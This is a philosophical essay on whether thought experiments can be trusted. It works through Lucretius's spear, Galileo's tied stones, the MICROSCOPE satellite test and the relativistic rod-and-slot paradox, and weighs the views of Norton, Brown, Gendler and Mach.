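# How far thought experiments can be trusted, and how to assess them

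## What a thought experiment is and what it would mean for one to be reliable

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone judges in thought to draw a conclusion about something beyond it. Physicists, philosophers, economists and theologians all use them. The practice is ancient, but the name is more recent. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted used it in 1811, and the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach made it familiar around 1900. Scholars still don't agree on a definition. On the broadest conception that Stuart, Fehige and Brown consider in *Thought Experiments*, planning a busy day might take several thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) objects to applying the term to every hypothetical case. Philosophers are interested in a narrower group, where a belief about the world, a concept or a moral rule rests on a situation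 that nobody has observed. They want to explain how anyone could learn about such things merely by imagining.

### The spear at the edge of the universe

In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius argued in *De Rerum Natura* (Leonard's translation, 1916) that space has no end. He supposes that space is finite and that a traveller runs to its outermost edge and throws a spear. Either the spear flies on, in which case there is space beyond the supposed edge, or something stops it, in which case that thing lies beyond the edge and takes up space itself. Wherever an opponent moves the edge, Lucretius promises to ask again what becomes of the spear. Stuart and colleagues mention an earlier version by the Greek mathematician Archytas of Tarentum.

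The example has the parts that any thought experiment has. The scenario is the imagined situation, including everything the description stipulates, here a finite space, an edge that a person can reach, and a spear. The verdict is the judgement of what would happen, or of what would be true or right, in the scenario. Lucretius judges that the spear would either fly on or hit something, and that either way there would be space beyond the edge. An inference then leads from the verdict to a conclusion about the target, which in this case is the extent of the universe. The reasoning runs as follows.

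1. If space is finite, it has an edge.
2. At any edge, a spear would either fly on or meet something that stops it.
3. Either way there is space beyond the edge, so it was not an edge.
4. Therefore space has no edge.
5. Therefore space is not finite.

The scenario supplies the second and third steps but not the first, which Lucretius took from ordinary objects. He observed that air separates one hill from another and that land bounds the sea. Finite things of that sort do have edges, with something else beyond them.

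But step 1 is false. Einstein, in *Relativity*, his popular account of the theory, imagined flat beings who live on the surface of a sphere and cannot leave it. They could travel for ever without reaching an edge, yet their world has a definite area. They would not even need to go round it to find this out. On a plane, the circumference of a circle divided by its diameter is always π. On a sphere of radius R, a circle drawn with a string of length r gives

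π · sin(r/R) / (r/R),

which is less than π, and the shortfall grows with the circle. (Beings confined to a very small patch could not detect it.) Einstein then described the same thing in three dimensions. Strings stretched out from one point in all directions would at first spread apart, later draw together, and finally meet at an opposite point. In such a space Lucretius's spear could fly on from every place where anyone threw it, and the space would still have a finite volume.

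In his 1854 lecture *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry*, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had already pointed out that a space without a boundary need not be infinite. A space with the same positive curvature everywhere is finite, however slight the curvature. Even flat space can be finite without an edge. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, describe the simplest example, a space like a box in which a traveller who leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. Searches of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, have found no firm sign of such a shape, but they have ruled out only some of the possibilities. Copi and colleagues write that only observation can show whether the universe is infinite.

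Lucretius's verdict that something must lie beyond the edge is open to doubt, since a spear might stop at an edge with nothing beyond to stop it. But even a reader who accepts the verdict can reject his conclusion that space is infinite. The more serious fault is his assumption that a finite space must have an edge. That assumption lies outside the story, so picturing the spear more carefully won't reveal it. Einstein exposed it with another imagined case. His task was much easier than Lucretius's, because he needed only to show that a finite space without an edge is conceivable. He left the size of the actual universe to physics and astronomy.

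### What people use thought experiments for

Some thought experiments illustrate a theory. Newton pictured a cannon on a hilltop firing balls further and further, until one falls towards the earth only as fast as the ground curves away, and so comes back to where it started. The moon stays in orbit in the same way. Calculation gives the same result, but the picture makes it easier to understand.

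Other thought experiments suggest a hypothesis. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen, in *Philosophical Thought Experiments as Heuristics for Theory Discovery*, concede that almost anything can set off a new idea, so they propose a stricter test. A thought experiment aids discovery in an interesting way if considering it makes it unsurprising that people arrived at the theory they did, and if this happens with some regularity. Their main example is the search for a definition of knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who hold true and well-supported beliefs and yet seem not to know, because their reasoning relies on a falsehood. The obvious repair was to require that knowledge rest on no false grounds. Keith Lehrer then imagined a man with good evidence that two people in his office, Nogot and Havit, each own a Ford. The man concludes that someone in the office owns one.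 He is wrong about Nogot and right about Havit, so he seems to know his conclusion even though one of his grounds is false. This suggested that knowledge must not depend *essentially* on a false ground, until a new story raised problems for that condition too. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen think the method works because people find it easier to see what blocks knowledge in a concrete case than to state general conditions for it. They acknowledge that it is fallible, but a procedure for finding candidate theories can be good even if most of the candidates fail.

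A thought experiment can also clarify what a theory implies. Helton (2023), in *Thought Experiments as Tools of Theory Clarification*, imagines Siobhan, who can give three apples to one person or one apple to each of three. Act utilitarianism holds that an action is permitted if and only if it maximizes well-being. Because a second apple does a person less good than a first, the theory requires Siobhan to share them out. A reader may have no feeling about what she ought to do and still come to understand utilitarianism better. Helton argues that this gain comes from inference. When teachers present a harder case, in which a doctor secretly kills one patient and uses his organs to save five, some have to draw units of well-being on the board before every student sees that the theory requires the killing. The case counts against utilitarianism only if the reader grasps both that the killing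 is wrong and that the theory requires it. Helton tentatively considers whether readers already had ample evidence that such killing is wrong, so that the story teaches them only about the theory. That is plausible for the doctor case, but less so for cases on which readers had no settled view.

The remaining uses are more ambitious. One is to expose a contradiction. For example, could an omnipotent God make a stone too heavy for God to lift? Whether the answer is yes or no, there is something God cannot do, so the idea of unlimited power seems inconsistent.

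Another use of thought experiments is to refute a general claim. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined that you wake up to find yourself connected to a famous unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your body for nine months. Most people judge that you may disconnect yourself. If they are correct, a right to life does not always include a right to whatever is needed to sustain life, and a common argument against abortion has a false premise.

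Thought experiments can also support a positive claim. Einstein reasoned that an observer in a sealed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. In the accelerating lift, a beam of light entering from the side would appear to curve downwards. Light must therefore curve in a gravitational field too.

In these last three uses, someone is supposed to accept a conclusion about the target because of the thought experiment, so it matters whether such conclusions tend to be true. This matters less in the other uses. Newton's cannon illustrates a theory that has independent support. A hypothesis suggested by a story must still be tested separately. A reader who uses a thought experiment to clarify a theory may misapply the theory, but can correct the mistake by checking it against the theory, and has not yet concluded anything about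 morality or nature.

Doubters often allow that thought experiments are "only" tools for provoking thought. This concedes a lot if it means that thought experiments help people discover definite hypotheses, which they can then state and test apart from the story. But it may mean only that thought experiments persuade people, changing their minds without giving them a new reason. Gendler (2007), in *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium*, draws on psychology to suggest that a concrete case can activate ways of representing a subject that an abstract description of the same content does not. This helps both people looking for an overlooked consideration and people trying to win an argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls stories designed to draw out a strong intuition "intuition pumps" and warns that philosophers often abuse them.

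### Reliability and intuition

A thought experiment is reliable if thought experiments of its kind tend to give true conclusions about the target, in conditions we can recognise. One true conclusion is not enough. If astronomers establish that the universe is infinite, Lucretius will have been right about space, but his spear thought experiment will be no better as evidence, because people in a finite spherical universe could reason in exactly the same way and be wrong. A reliable method can still fail sometimes, as telescopes and witnesses do. We need to recognise the conditions in which it works because a method that works for falling weights but fails for the shape of the cosmos is useful only to someone who can tell the two kinds of question apart.

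People usually judge quickly, without working it out, that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist. Philosophers call such a response an intuition, which is a judgement, or an inclination to judge, that comes without conscious reasoning. *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* (Pust, 2017) reports that some philosophers take intuitions to be beliefs of some kind, while others take them to be conscious states with a distinctive character. A special state comparable to seeing might justify a belief by itself, as seeing does, whereas an ordinary judgement made quickly is only as reliable as the knowledge and habits behind it. On either view it makes sense to ask what produced the intuition and whether other people share it, so one can examine a thought experiment without first settling what intuitions are.

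### Targets and the checks on a verdict

The right way to check a thought experiment depends on its target. If the target is nature, the check is observation. Einstein's lift passed that check when astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the sun during the eclipse of 1919. Sometimes the check has to be indirect. One of Mach's favourite examples, taken from Simon Stevin, is about whether a chain draped over two frictionless slopes that meet at a peak will slide. If extra links hanging below joined the chain's ends, any sliding would go on for ever. Nobody can build a frictionless slope, but long experience is evidence against perpetual motion, so the chain must be at rest.

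When a thought experiment is about a concept, such as knowledge, the natural check is whether competent users of the word agree about the case and apply the word the same way elsewhere. Alvin Goldman, in *Philosophical intuitions*, notes that philosophers give imaginary examples as much weight as real ones, and asks how that could be sensible if they were investigating natural phenomena. A chemist would not give an invented sample of gold the same weight as a real one. Agreement among speakers can show what their concept is, but not that the concept is worth having.

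The best way to check a claim that something is possible is to describe it fully and consistently, as Riemann's geometry does for a finite space without an edge. A mental picture is much weaker evidence. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes wanted thought experiments to respect the known laws of nature, and she complained that stories about people who split like amoebas leave out the background we would need to decide what to say about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that physicists learn a good deal by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had followed an inverse cube law. This example shows that her rule is too strict, but it doesn't answer her complaint, because equations determine what follows from a different law of gravity and nothing comparable determines what follows if people split.

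A thought experiment's verdict is hardest to check when it concerns morals, because there is no agreed observation to test it against. One can ask whether the verdict stays the same when details that should not matter are changed, whether it fits principles and other verdicts that seem well founded, and whether its causes have any connection with right and wrong. The first two checks mostly compare moral judgements with one another, so they would miss an error that all those judgements share.

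Given all this, philosophers disagree about how much thought experiments can establish. Some think they give knowledge. James Robert Brown holds that a few of them let us grasp laws of nature without new observations. Others think they only repackage existing knowledge. John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument in pictorial form and proves no more than that argument does. Still others think they mislead. The physicist Pierre Duhem, on the usual reading, wanted them out of science altogether, and Wilkes wanted philosophers to stop relying on them for questions about personal identity. Lucretius's spear fits Norton's view well, since writing out the steps exposes the bad premise. Brown's favourite example, Galileo's falling bodies, is a harder test of Norton's view because its conclusion is correct.

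## Galileo's falling bodies and whether imagining can tell us about nature

According to Galileo, Aristotle held that a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast through the same medium. Galileo attacked this claim in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo questions them both. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reproduces the passage in English. Sagredo says he has tested the claim and found that a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more, dropped from 200 cubits (roughly a hundred metres), lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati replies that, even without the experiment, a short argument proves that a heavier body falls no faster than a lighter one of the same material.

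### The two stones

Salviati supposes that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a smaller one at four, then imagines them tied together. His argument has four premises.

1. Every falling body has a natural speed, which only a push can increase and only a resistance can reduce.
2. A heavier body has a greater natural speed than a lighter one.
3. When a faster and a slower body fall tied together, the slower one holds back the faster and the faster one hurries the slower, so the pair falls at a speed between the two.
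4. The two stones tied together are one body, which is heavier than the large stone.

Premise 3 gives the pair a speed below eight. Premises 2 and 4 give it a speed above eight, and if speed is exactly proportional to weight, as Aristotle supposed, it should be twelve. The pair can't fall both more slowly and faster than the large stone, so at least one premise is false. Galileo rejects premise 2, the claim that heavier bodies fall faster. (He knew by then that falling bodies gather speed. The argument works just as well if "speed" means the speed after a given time.)

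The same conflict arises for any theory on which speed grows with total weight, whatever the numbers. The weight of a whole is the sum of the weights of its parts, but on premise 3 the speed of a tied pair lies somewhere between the speeds of its parts. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, cites Gendler's general point that a quantity that averages out in this way cannot be directly proportional to one that adds up.

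### What an Aristotelian could have replied

A contradiction shows that some premise is false without showing which. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, describes two ways an Aristotelian could avoid the contradiction, and notes that Gendler had made similar points in 1998. Both ways depend on whether the tied stones are one body or two.

The contradiction disappears whether the joined bodies count as one body or two. If they are one body, its total weight determines its natural speed, which is greater than eight. No slower part remains to hold it back, so premise 3 doesn't apply. If they are still two bodies, each interferes with the other and they fall at an intermediate speed, but nothing has their combined weight, so premise 4 is false.

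The Aristotelian now needs a rule for when two bodies become one, and Schrenk finds a basis for it in Salviati's own words. Simplicio protests that the small stone must add to the weight of the large one. Salviati answers that a handful of hemp laid on a stone makes it heavier on a balance, but doesn't press on it while both are falling. He compares this to trying to strike a man with a lance when he is running away as fast as you can follow. An Aristotelian could turn this into a contrived but consistent rule that stones tied together on the ground form one body, while stones that meet in mid-air remain two.

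The philosopher Simon Blackburn's version of the story makes this way out look much worse. He imagines a heavy dumbbell whose connecting rod becomes thinner and thinner until someone cuts it. Before the cut there is one heavy body, and afterwards there are two light ones, so on Aristotle's theory the cut must suddenly change the speed. With Galileo's numbers, cutting a thread would slow one stone from twelve to eight and the other from twelve to four. Schrenk agrees that this is nearly unbelievable, but he insists that experience is what rules it out, so the argument is no longer the proof "without further experiment" that Salviati promised.

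Schrenk is right about the logic, but this only slightly weakens Galileo's argument, because people already had very good reason to think that a thread can't make so much difference. Galileo himself defended premise 3 by appeal to ordinary experience. In *De Motu*, a manuscript from about 1590 that he never published, he remarks that a piece of wood tied to an inflated bladder falls more slowly than the wood alone and faster than the bladder alone. The only observations the thought experiment needs to refute Aristotle are ones people had already made.

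### The step from refutation to law

Salviati then infers that large and small bodies fall at the same speed. As Schrenk points out, this doesn't follow from the failure of Aristotle's rule. Lighter bodies might fall faster than heavy ones, or different bodies might behave differently.

The gap closes if we also assume that speed depends only on weight. In notes written in 1634–35 against an Aristotelian critic, Antonio Rocco, Galileo imagined two equal bricks falling side by side. They fall at the same speed, so if they join, neither can speed up or slow down the other, and the double brick falls as fast as a single one. The same reasoning applies when a third brick joins, and so on for any number. Any two weights can be treated as multiples of some small unit, so all weights fall at the same speed.

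This is a good proof, but it depends heavily on the assumption that only weight matters, which the tied stones do not support. Galileo did not rely on that assumption, since his stated conclusion covers only bodies "of the same specific gravity", meaning the same density. Sagredo adds that Salviati can hardly expect his listeners to believe that cork falls as fast as lead. El Skaf complains that philosophers usually leave out the restriction to equal density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, credits Galileo with showing with this thought experiment that *all* bodies fall at the same speed.

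The restriction matters because a rival theory survives the argument. Suppose that speed depends on the material a body is made of, and is proportional to its density. A large lump of lead and a small one then fall alike, as Galileo concluded. If someone ties a ball of lead to a ball of cork, with masses m₁ and m₂ and volumes V₁ and V₂, the pair has the average density

(m₁ + m₂) / (V₁ + V₂),

which always lies between the densities of the two balls. The rival theory therefore predicts an intermediate speed for the pair, just as premise 3 requires. Total weight increases when the balls are tied together, but on this theory total weight has no influence on speed, so no contradiction arises.

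Galileo himself held a version of this rival. In *De Motu* he argued that a body's speed is proportional to the difference between its density and that of the medium. On this account, if two bodies of equal size weigh 8 and 6, and the same volume of the medium weighs 4, they fall at speeds of 4 and 2. In a vacuum, which weighs nothing, their speeds would be 8 and 6. Palmieri (2005), in *Spuntar lo scoglio più duro*, points out that the same manuscript contains the thought experiment of the tied bodies, and that Galileo thought it perfectly compatible with this account. He accepted the thought experiment's conclusion and still held that gold falls faster than silver in a vacuum.

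Observations of how bodies fall in different media helped to change Galileo's mind. In mercury, gold sinks while the other metals float. In air, a ball of gold that falls 100 cubits finishes less than four fingers' breadth ahead of a ball of copper. Since the differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, he judged it "highly probable" that they vanish in a vacuum.

But his old theory also predicts that the relative differences in speed shrink as the medium thins. Palmieri gives the example of two bodies of equal volume that weigh 10 and 30. In a medium of weight 8 their speeds are 2 and 22, a ratio of eleven to one. In a medium of weight 1 their speeds are 9 and 29, a ratio of just over three to one. In a vacuum the ratio is still three to one, so the speeds never become equal.

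Galileo needed something else to decide between the theories, so he looked at how the differences develop during a fall. A lead ball and an inflated bladder of the same size stay fairly close for the first few cubits, but over a long fall the gap between them grows, even as a proportion of the distance covered. Galileo argued that the densities cannot explain this changing ratio because they stay the same. Air resistance can, because it increases with speed. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on observed falls and a theory of resistance, neither of which appears in the story of the two stones. In the notes against Rocco, he called his grounds for the general law "conjectures".

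### Titanium and platinum in orbit

A much more exact test came from MICROSCOPE, a French satellite that operated from 2016 to 2018. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022) report its final results in *MICROSCOPE mission*. The satellite carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other. One was made of a titanium alloy with a density of 4.42 grams per cubic centimetre, and the other of a platinum alloy with a density of 19.97. Anything in orbit is constantly falling around the earth, so the cylinders could fall for months without landing. Electrostatic forces kept them in position relative to each other. If one had tended to fall faster, holding it in place would have taken a different force, and the team looked for such a difference.

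They expressed the result as a ratio of the two accelerations,

η = 2(a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂),

which is zero if the bodies fall alike. If acceleration were proportional to density, η would be about −1.3 for titanium and platinum. Touboul and colleagues found

η = [−1.5 ± 2.3 (statistical) ± 1.5 (systematic)] × 10⁻¹⁵.

This is zero to within a few parts in a million billion. A control pair of platinum cylinders gave 0.0 ± 1.1 on the same scale, counting only statistical error.

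The result rules out the theory Galileo held in the 1590s, but not every theory on which a body's material affects how it falls, since the effect could be too small for the satellite to detect. Touboul and colleagues explain that attempts to unite gravity with quantum physics give reasons to look for new, extremely weak forces, which might act slightly differently on different substances. Looking for them would have little point if the thought experiment about two tied stones had already shown that composition makes no difference.

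### Seeing a law or deriving it

Galileo's narrower conclusion, that bodies of the same material fall at the same rate whatever their size, is still a conclusion about nature. Readers can reach it without doing an experiment, and philosophers disagree about how.

Brown thinks that the best thought experiments destroy an old theory and also let us see its replacement. In his version of Galileo's case, which uses a cannon ball and a musket ball, the old theory implies that the pair must fall both faster and more slowly than the cannon ball alone. The reader sees at once that the only solution is for everything to fall at the same speed. Grundmann (2015) sets out Brown's reasoning in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*. We gain this knowledge without making new observations, so it does not come from experience. It is not a truth of logic either, since logic does not rule out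 that a body's colour affects its speed. Brown concludes that we perceive the law with the mind, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive truths about numbers. On his view, laws of nature are relations between abstract properties that exist outside space and time. He accepts that this kind of perception can go wrong.

The argument's weak step is inferring "not from experience" from "no new observations". Grundmann describes a hiker who wonders whether she can jump across a small river, imagines the leap and judges that she would make it. She hasn't consulted a list of facts about jumping, but experience has trained her imagination, and her judgement is only as good as that training. A reader who imagines a small stone holding back a large one could be doing the same. Grundmann offers the Platonist one reply, that people convinced by Galileo hardly seem to be relying on general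 knowledge about how speeds combine. This fairly challenges the idea that they have a stated premise in mind, but the hiker's judgement depends on experience even though she has no such premise either.

The history seems to me even more damaging to Brown. If the tied bodies let a careful thinker see that all bodies fall alike, Galileo should have seen it in the 1590s, but he saw only that size makes no difference. Modern readers who find the general law obvious have usually learned it already, and Palmieri warns that such long-established assumptions affect how we judge old thought experiments. Brown could claim only the narrower law about bodies of one material, but then his favourite case would no longer show the mind going directly from a refutation to a universal law, which was what made it impressive.

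In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), Norton argues that thought experiments give us knowledge without any special perception. The knowledge comes from premises, stated or unstated, that rest on experience, and we reach the conclusion from them by ordinary deductive or inductive reasoning. He has found no thought experiment in science that he could not reconstruct as an argument. He compares thought experiments to an oracle that claims mysterious powers, which nobody would believe in if all its predictions could also be made by simple inference from experience.

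Norton's reconstruction of Galileo's thought experiment makes a strong case for this view. As El Skaf reports, Norton found that the final step, to the conclusion that all bodies fall equally fast, requires the hidden assumption that speed depends only on weight. The assumption is false in air and holds well enough only in special cases, such as very heavy, compact objects in a very thin medium. Norton therefore called this step "more like a clumsy fudge or a stumble" than a glimpse of Platonic laws. Picturing the stones more vividly would never have revealed the assumption, because nothing in the picture corresponds to it.

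Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, objects to Norton that an argument written afterwards may not be how anyone reached the conclusion, since people can reach the same conclusion in different ways. She adds that some thought experiments are hard to put into sentences at all. We can see that a square peg won't go through a round hole of the same diameter by picturing it, without listing premises.

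Palmieri's history strengthens the objection. He calls the version of Galileo's argument that circulates among philosophers "no more than a cartoon". In *De Motu* Galileo started from floating wood. He imagined a large beam and a chip of the same wood floating on water that gradually becomes lighter, and asked who would expect the beam to sink first. Then he imagined mixing sand into floating wax until it just began to sink, and asked why a fragment of the mixture should sink more slowly than the whole. He added the tied bodies afterwards, as confirmation. By the 1630s he was also reasoning that a hundred-pound ball would hardly feel heavy to someone whose hand moved down beneath it as fast as it fell. Even this history needs some caution, because part of it comes from Galileo's recollections decades later.

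Norton claims that every scientific thought experiment can be rebuilt as an argument with the same result, and also that performing one is carrying out an argument. Palmieri's evidence makes the second claim doubtful, at least if "argument" suggests orderly steps from premises to conclusion. It doesn't affect the first claim. Mathematicians often find a theorem by trial and error and prove it later, and the proof is still what justifies it. Similarly, readers can use Norton's reconstruction to judge whether to believe Galileo's conclusion, even if it doesn't show how he reached it.

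It is harder to say where the premises get their support. Suppose a reader accepts premise 3, that the slower stone holds back the faster, only because she has just pictured the two stones and the string. Then the picture provides part of her reason, and anyone who simply lists premise 3 as a sentence in the argument takes that reason for granted. Norton can reply that her past experience is the real evidence and that the picture only brings it to mind.

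### Reorganised concepts and stored experience

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made that idea an important part of his account. Cooper explains that, for Kuhn, scientists often notice things that don't fit their theory, ignore them and half forget them. A well-made thought experiment brings these observations back to mind, and can begin to change the concepts that made them easy to overlook. An Aristotelian would have seen large and small stones land almost together many times without attaching any importance to it. Kuhn's account explains how someone can learn without making new observations, and why the conclusion can feel familiar, since the lesson was already in memory. But Cooper objects, and Kuhn partly conceded, that it can't cover every case. Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light, which nobody remembers doing.

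Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, defends the stronger claim that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scenario can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information would not. The Aristotelian's ways of avoiding the contradiction show why someone might think so. Given only a list of premises, an Aristotelian can reasonably deny that the joined stones are one body, or deny that they are two. This is much harder to do while picturing a piece of string and believing that the knot determines how fast the stones fall. On this view, the reader finds a contradiction and also stops thinking of natural speed as something that weight determines. Gendler claims no more than this for the thought experiment, so the problem of different materials is no objection to her view.

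Norton replies that plain arguments can reorganise concepts too. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer leads to a contradiction, so mathematicians had to abandon their simple idea of a set. Norton also doubts that a vivid setting is a good guide to which premise to reject, because it may direct attention to the wrong one.

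In *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, Picha (2011) replies that Gendler's plain version of Galileo's argument leaves out too much, and that a fuller version, still without any particular stones or string, is just as strong as the thought experiment. He seems right about justification. "Tying two bodies loosely together does not make them fall much faster" is a general premise, and stating it is enough to block the Aristotelian's escape. Gendler may still be right that hardly anyone would think of stating it, or find it convincing, without a particular case in front of them.

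Mach's view comes closest to explaining why the case has this effect. He thought that we learn far more from experience than we put into words, and that thought experiments draw on this "instinctive knowledge". His best example is Stevin's chain, a closed loop draped over two slopes. The chain must lie still, because otherwise it would never stop moving. The links hanging below the slopes are symmetrical and pull equally on both sides, so removing them changes nothing.

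If one slope is twice as long as the other, it carries twice as many links, yet the chain balances, so a weight on the long slope must balance half that weight on the short one. Stevin obtained this law without weighing anything, but it still depends on experience. We have all seen ropes and chains hang still, and we have never seen one start to circulate by itself. Norton would write this down as a premise about perpetual motion. Mach can allow that most people have never formulated such a premise and simply expect the chain to stay where it is.

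More recent writers, including the philosopher and cognitive scientist Nancy Nersessian, describe the process as running a mental model, an imagined working likeness of the situation. The reader follows the story to build the model, then runs it, and can discover things she would not have found by applying logical rules to sentences. This account fits the examples of the hiker and the square peg, and it explains why imagining can be quick and easy when the matching argument is slow and hard.

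The Stanford Encyclopedia says the main difficulty is explaining how something that isn't made of statements can give someone a reason to change a belief. Norton adds that some thought experiments in physics consist of explicit mathematical derivations, which look purely like arguments. A defender can accept this and say people use models in some cases and derivations in others.

A more serious problem for reliability is that a model trained on experience is limited by that experience. We usually see things fall in air, where cork and feathers lag behind lead. Even after hearing the whole argument, Simplicio finds it hard to believe that bird-shot falls as fast as a cannon ball. Someone who simply pictures lead and cork falling in a vacuum may well see the lead land first. Checking the model for consistency won't correct this. Cooper proposes that a scenario is possible if we can build a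 consistent model of it, but the theory that all bodies fall alike and the theory that denser bodies fall faster both pass that test.

Norton, Gendler and Mach can all accept that Galileo's reader draws on past experience of how things move, so their views are closer than their disputes suggest. They disagree about whether she uses that experience as a premise, a way of organising concepts or a trained expectation. Brown alone adds another source of knowledge, and Galileo's early theory is evidence that this source wasn't available to him when he needed it. Whatever goes on in people's heads, Norton's method makes a conclusion easier to check, because we can inspect a written premise but usually not an expectation. Norton also argues that, since thought experiments can err, we could use them reliably only if the good ones had a form we can recognise. Galileo's stones are an easy test of that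 claim, since the law they suggest turned out to be true.

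## The rod and the slot, and how a convincing thought experiment goes wrong

Norton examines a thought experiment with a false conclusion to see how thought experiments fail. It concerns length contraction, an effect predicted by Einstein's special theory of relativity. An object moving past an observer at speed v is shortened along its direction of motion to √(1 − v²/c²) times its length at rest, where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the change is too small to notice.

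### A rod that seems both to pass and not to pass

In one thought experiment, someone cuts a long rod out of a flat metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod exactly fits. Far out in space, the rod starts above the plate and to one side, then moves steadily and diagonally towards the slot, always parallel to it. For an observer on the plate, the rod is moving partly along its own length, so it contracts and passes through easily. For an observer on the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot contracts and the rod is too long to go through. These conclusions can't both be right, because the rod either goes through or doesn't.

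If motion never changed the length of anything, the rod and the slot would fit each other from both points of view, so it can seem that contraction isn't real. Einstein was already resisting this kind of attack in 1911. Norton's reconstruction of the argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

1. Seen from the plate, the rod contracts and passes through the slot.
2. Seen from the rod, the same thing happens with rod and slot exchanged.
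3. If so, the slot contracts and the rod cannot pass.
4. The rod therefore both passes and does not pass.
5. Some consistent account of motion must be possible, and the only one that avoids this result is one on which motion does not affect length.
6. Therefore moving bodies do not contract.

Premise 2 is false. The rod and the slot are parallel for the observer on the plate, but for the observer on the rod they are at an angle, and a rod can pass through a slot shorter than itself if they are at an angle. Without premise 2 there is no contradiction, and so no reason to give up length contraction.

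### The same event in numbers

A simplified version shows where the angle comes from. The rod and the slot are each 1 metre long at rest. The rod moves parallel to the slot at 0.6 of the speed of light, while the rod and the plate slowly approach each other. At that speed the contraction factor is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. For the observer on the plate, the rod is 0.8 metres long and its two ends pass through the slot at the same moment, with 20 centimetres to spare.

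For the observer on the rod, the rod is 1 metre long and the slot is only 0.8 metres. However, relativity also affects what counts as "the same moment". If two events in different places are simultaneous for one observer, they are not simultaneous for another who is moving along the line between them. The time difference is

Δt = γvΔx/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here γ is 1.25 and Δx, the distance between the two crossings as measured on the plate, is 0.8 metres, so Δt is about 2.0 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The rod's front end crosses first, and in the next 2 nanoseconds the slot slides 0.36 metres towards the rear end. The slot can therefore let through ends up to 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16 metres apart, and the rod's ends are only 1 metre apart.

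Since the front crosses before the rear, the plate can't be parallel to the rod. Schmidt and Schoedl (2024), in *The role of the Silberstein/Thomas/Wigner-rotation in the rod and slit paradox*, give the angle ψ between them as

tan ψ = γvV/c²,

where V is the speed at which rod and plate approach each other. If V is 3 kilometres per second, the plate slopes by less than a hundredth of a millimetre over the length of the rod. That is enough, because at such a low speed the plate takes 2 nanoseconds to close even this gap. (The rod and the plate must be thinner still, or the rod will hit the end of the slot on its way through.)

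Physicists who agree that the rod passes have still disagreed about why. In a 2006 paper, Iyer and Prabhu concluded that relativity makes no difference to the outcome, since a long rod at an angle can pass through a short slot in ordinary mechanics too. Schmidt and Schoedl reply that in R. Shaw's original 1962 version, nobody turns the rod or the plate, so the angle between them is itself an effect of relativity.

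Premise 2 seems obvious because people assume that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. Contraction is the strange part, so readers suspect it instead. Norton argues against Gendler that a vivid setting can direct attention to the wrong premise, and this case is his main evidence.

### Norton's search for a mark of correctness

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton defends what he calls the reliability thesis, which says that if people can use thought experiments reliably, then thought experiments must be arguments that justify their conclusions, or we must be able to reconstruct them as such arguments. He starts from the fact that thought experiments sometimes give wrong results. They haven't succeeded consistently enough to justify trusting them all, and supporters of almost every scientific theory, true or false, have found some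 that favour it. Yet we seem to have good reason to believe the results of some thought experiments. Those must have a recognisable feature that distinguishes them from the rest, and Norton calls this feature a mark.

He argues that this mark must lie in the thought experiment itself, because a reader who knows nothing about its author or history can judge from a written account whether it succeeds. The mark can't depend on every detail, since Einstein's lift could be made of wood, steel or brass. A good thought experiment must therefore have a structure that makes it work and details that anyone can change. Logicians likewise separate an argument's form from its content, and a good form ensures that true premises lead to a true conclusion, or at least a probable one. Norton concludes that the mark is a form that some logic permits. He means "logic" very broadly, but expects the familiar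 kinds to be enough, because logicians have had centuries to notice any others that scientists were using.

The rod and slot argument is a problem for this proposal because its form is valid, meaning that its conclusion would be true if all its premises were. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, makes the general point that good form is not enough for knowledge, since the premises must also be true. Premise 2 is false, but readers can't tell that from the story alone; they have to know some relativity. Logical form can therefore be only part of the mark.

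Form helps even less when the reasoning is inductive, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises guarantee. Stuart uses an example from Norton's own work on induction. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius, we can expect other pure samples to do the same, but if one sample of wax melts at 91 degrees, we can't expect all wax to do so. The two inferences have the same form, and the first is good because of a fact about chemical elements. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, concedes that for inductive thought experiments the mark must include background facts of this kind, and he leaves it to others to work out whether the revised argument succeeds. He concedes more than he suggests, because his argument required a mark that readers could find in the thought experiment itself, and they often can't check background facts there.

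### Eyesight and mental models

The rod and slot case is also awkward for the Platonist view. It seems to be the kind of thought experiment Brown admires most, since it appears to destroy one theory and establish another, yet the result is wrong. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown points out that our eyes make mistakes too, and we still trust them. People trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how the retina works, so he doesn't think he needs a full theory of how the mind perceives laws.

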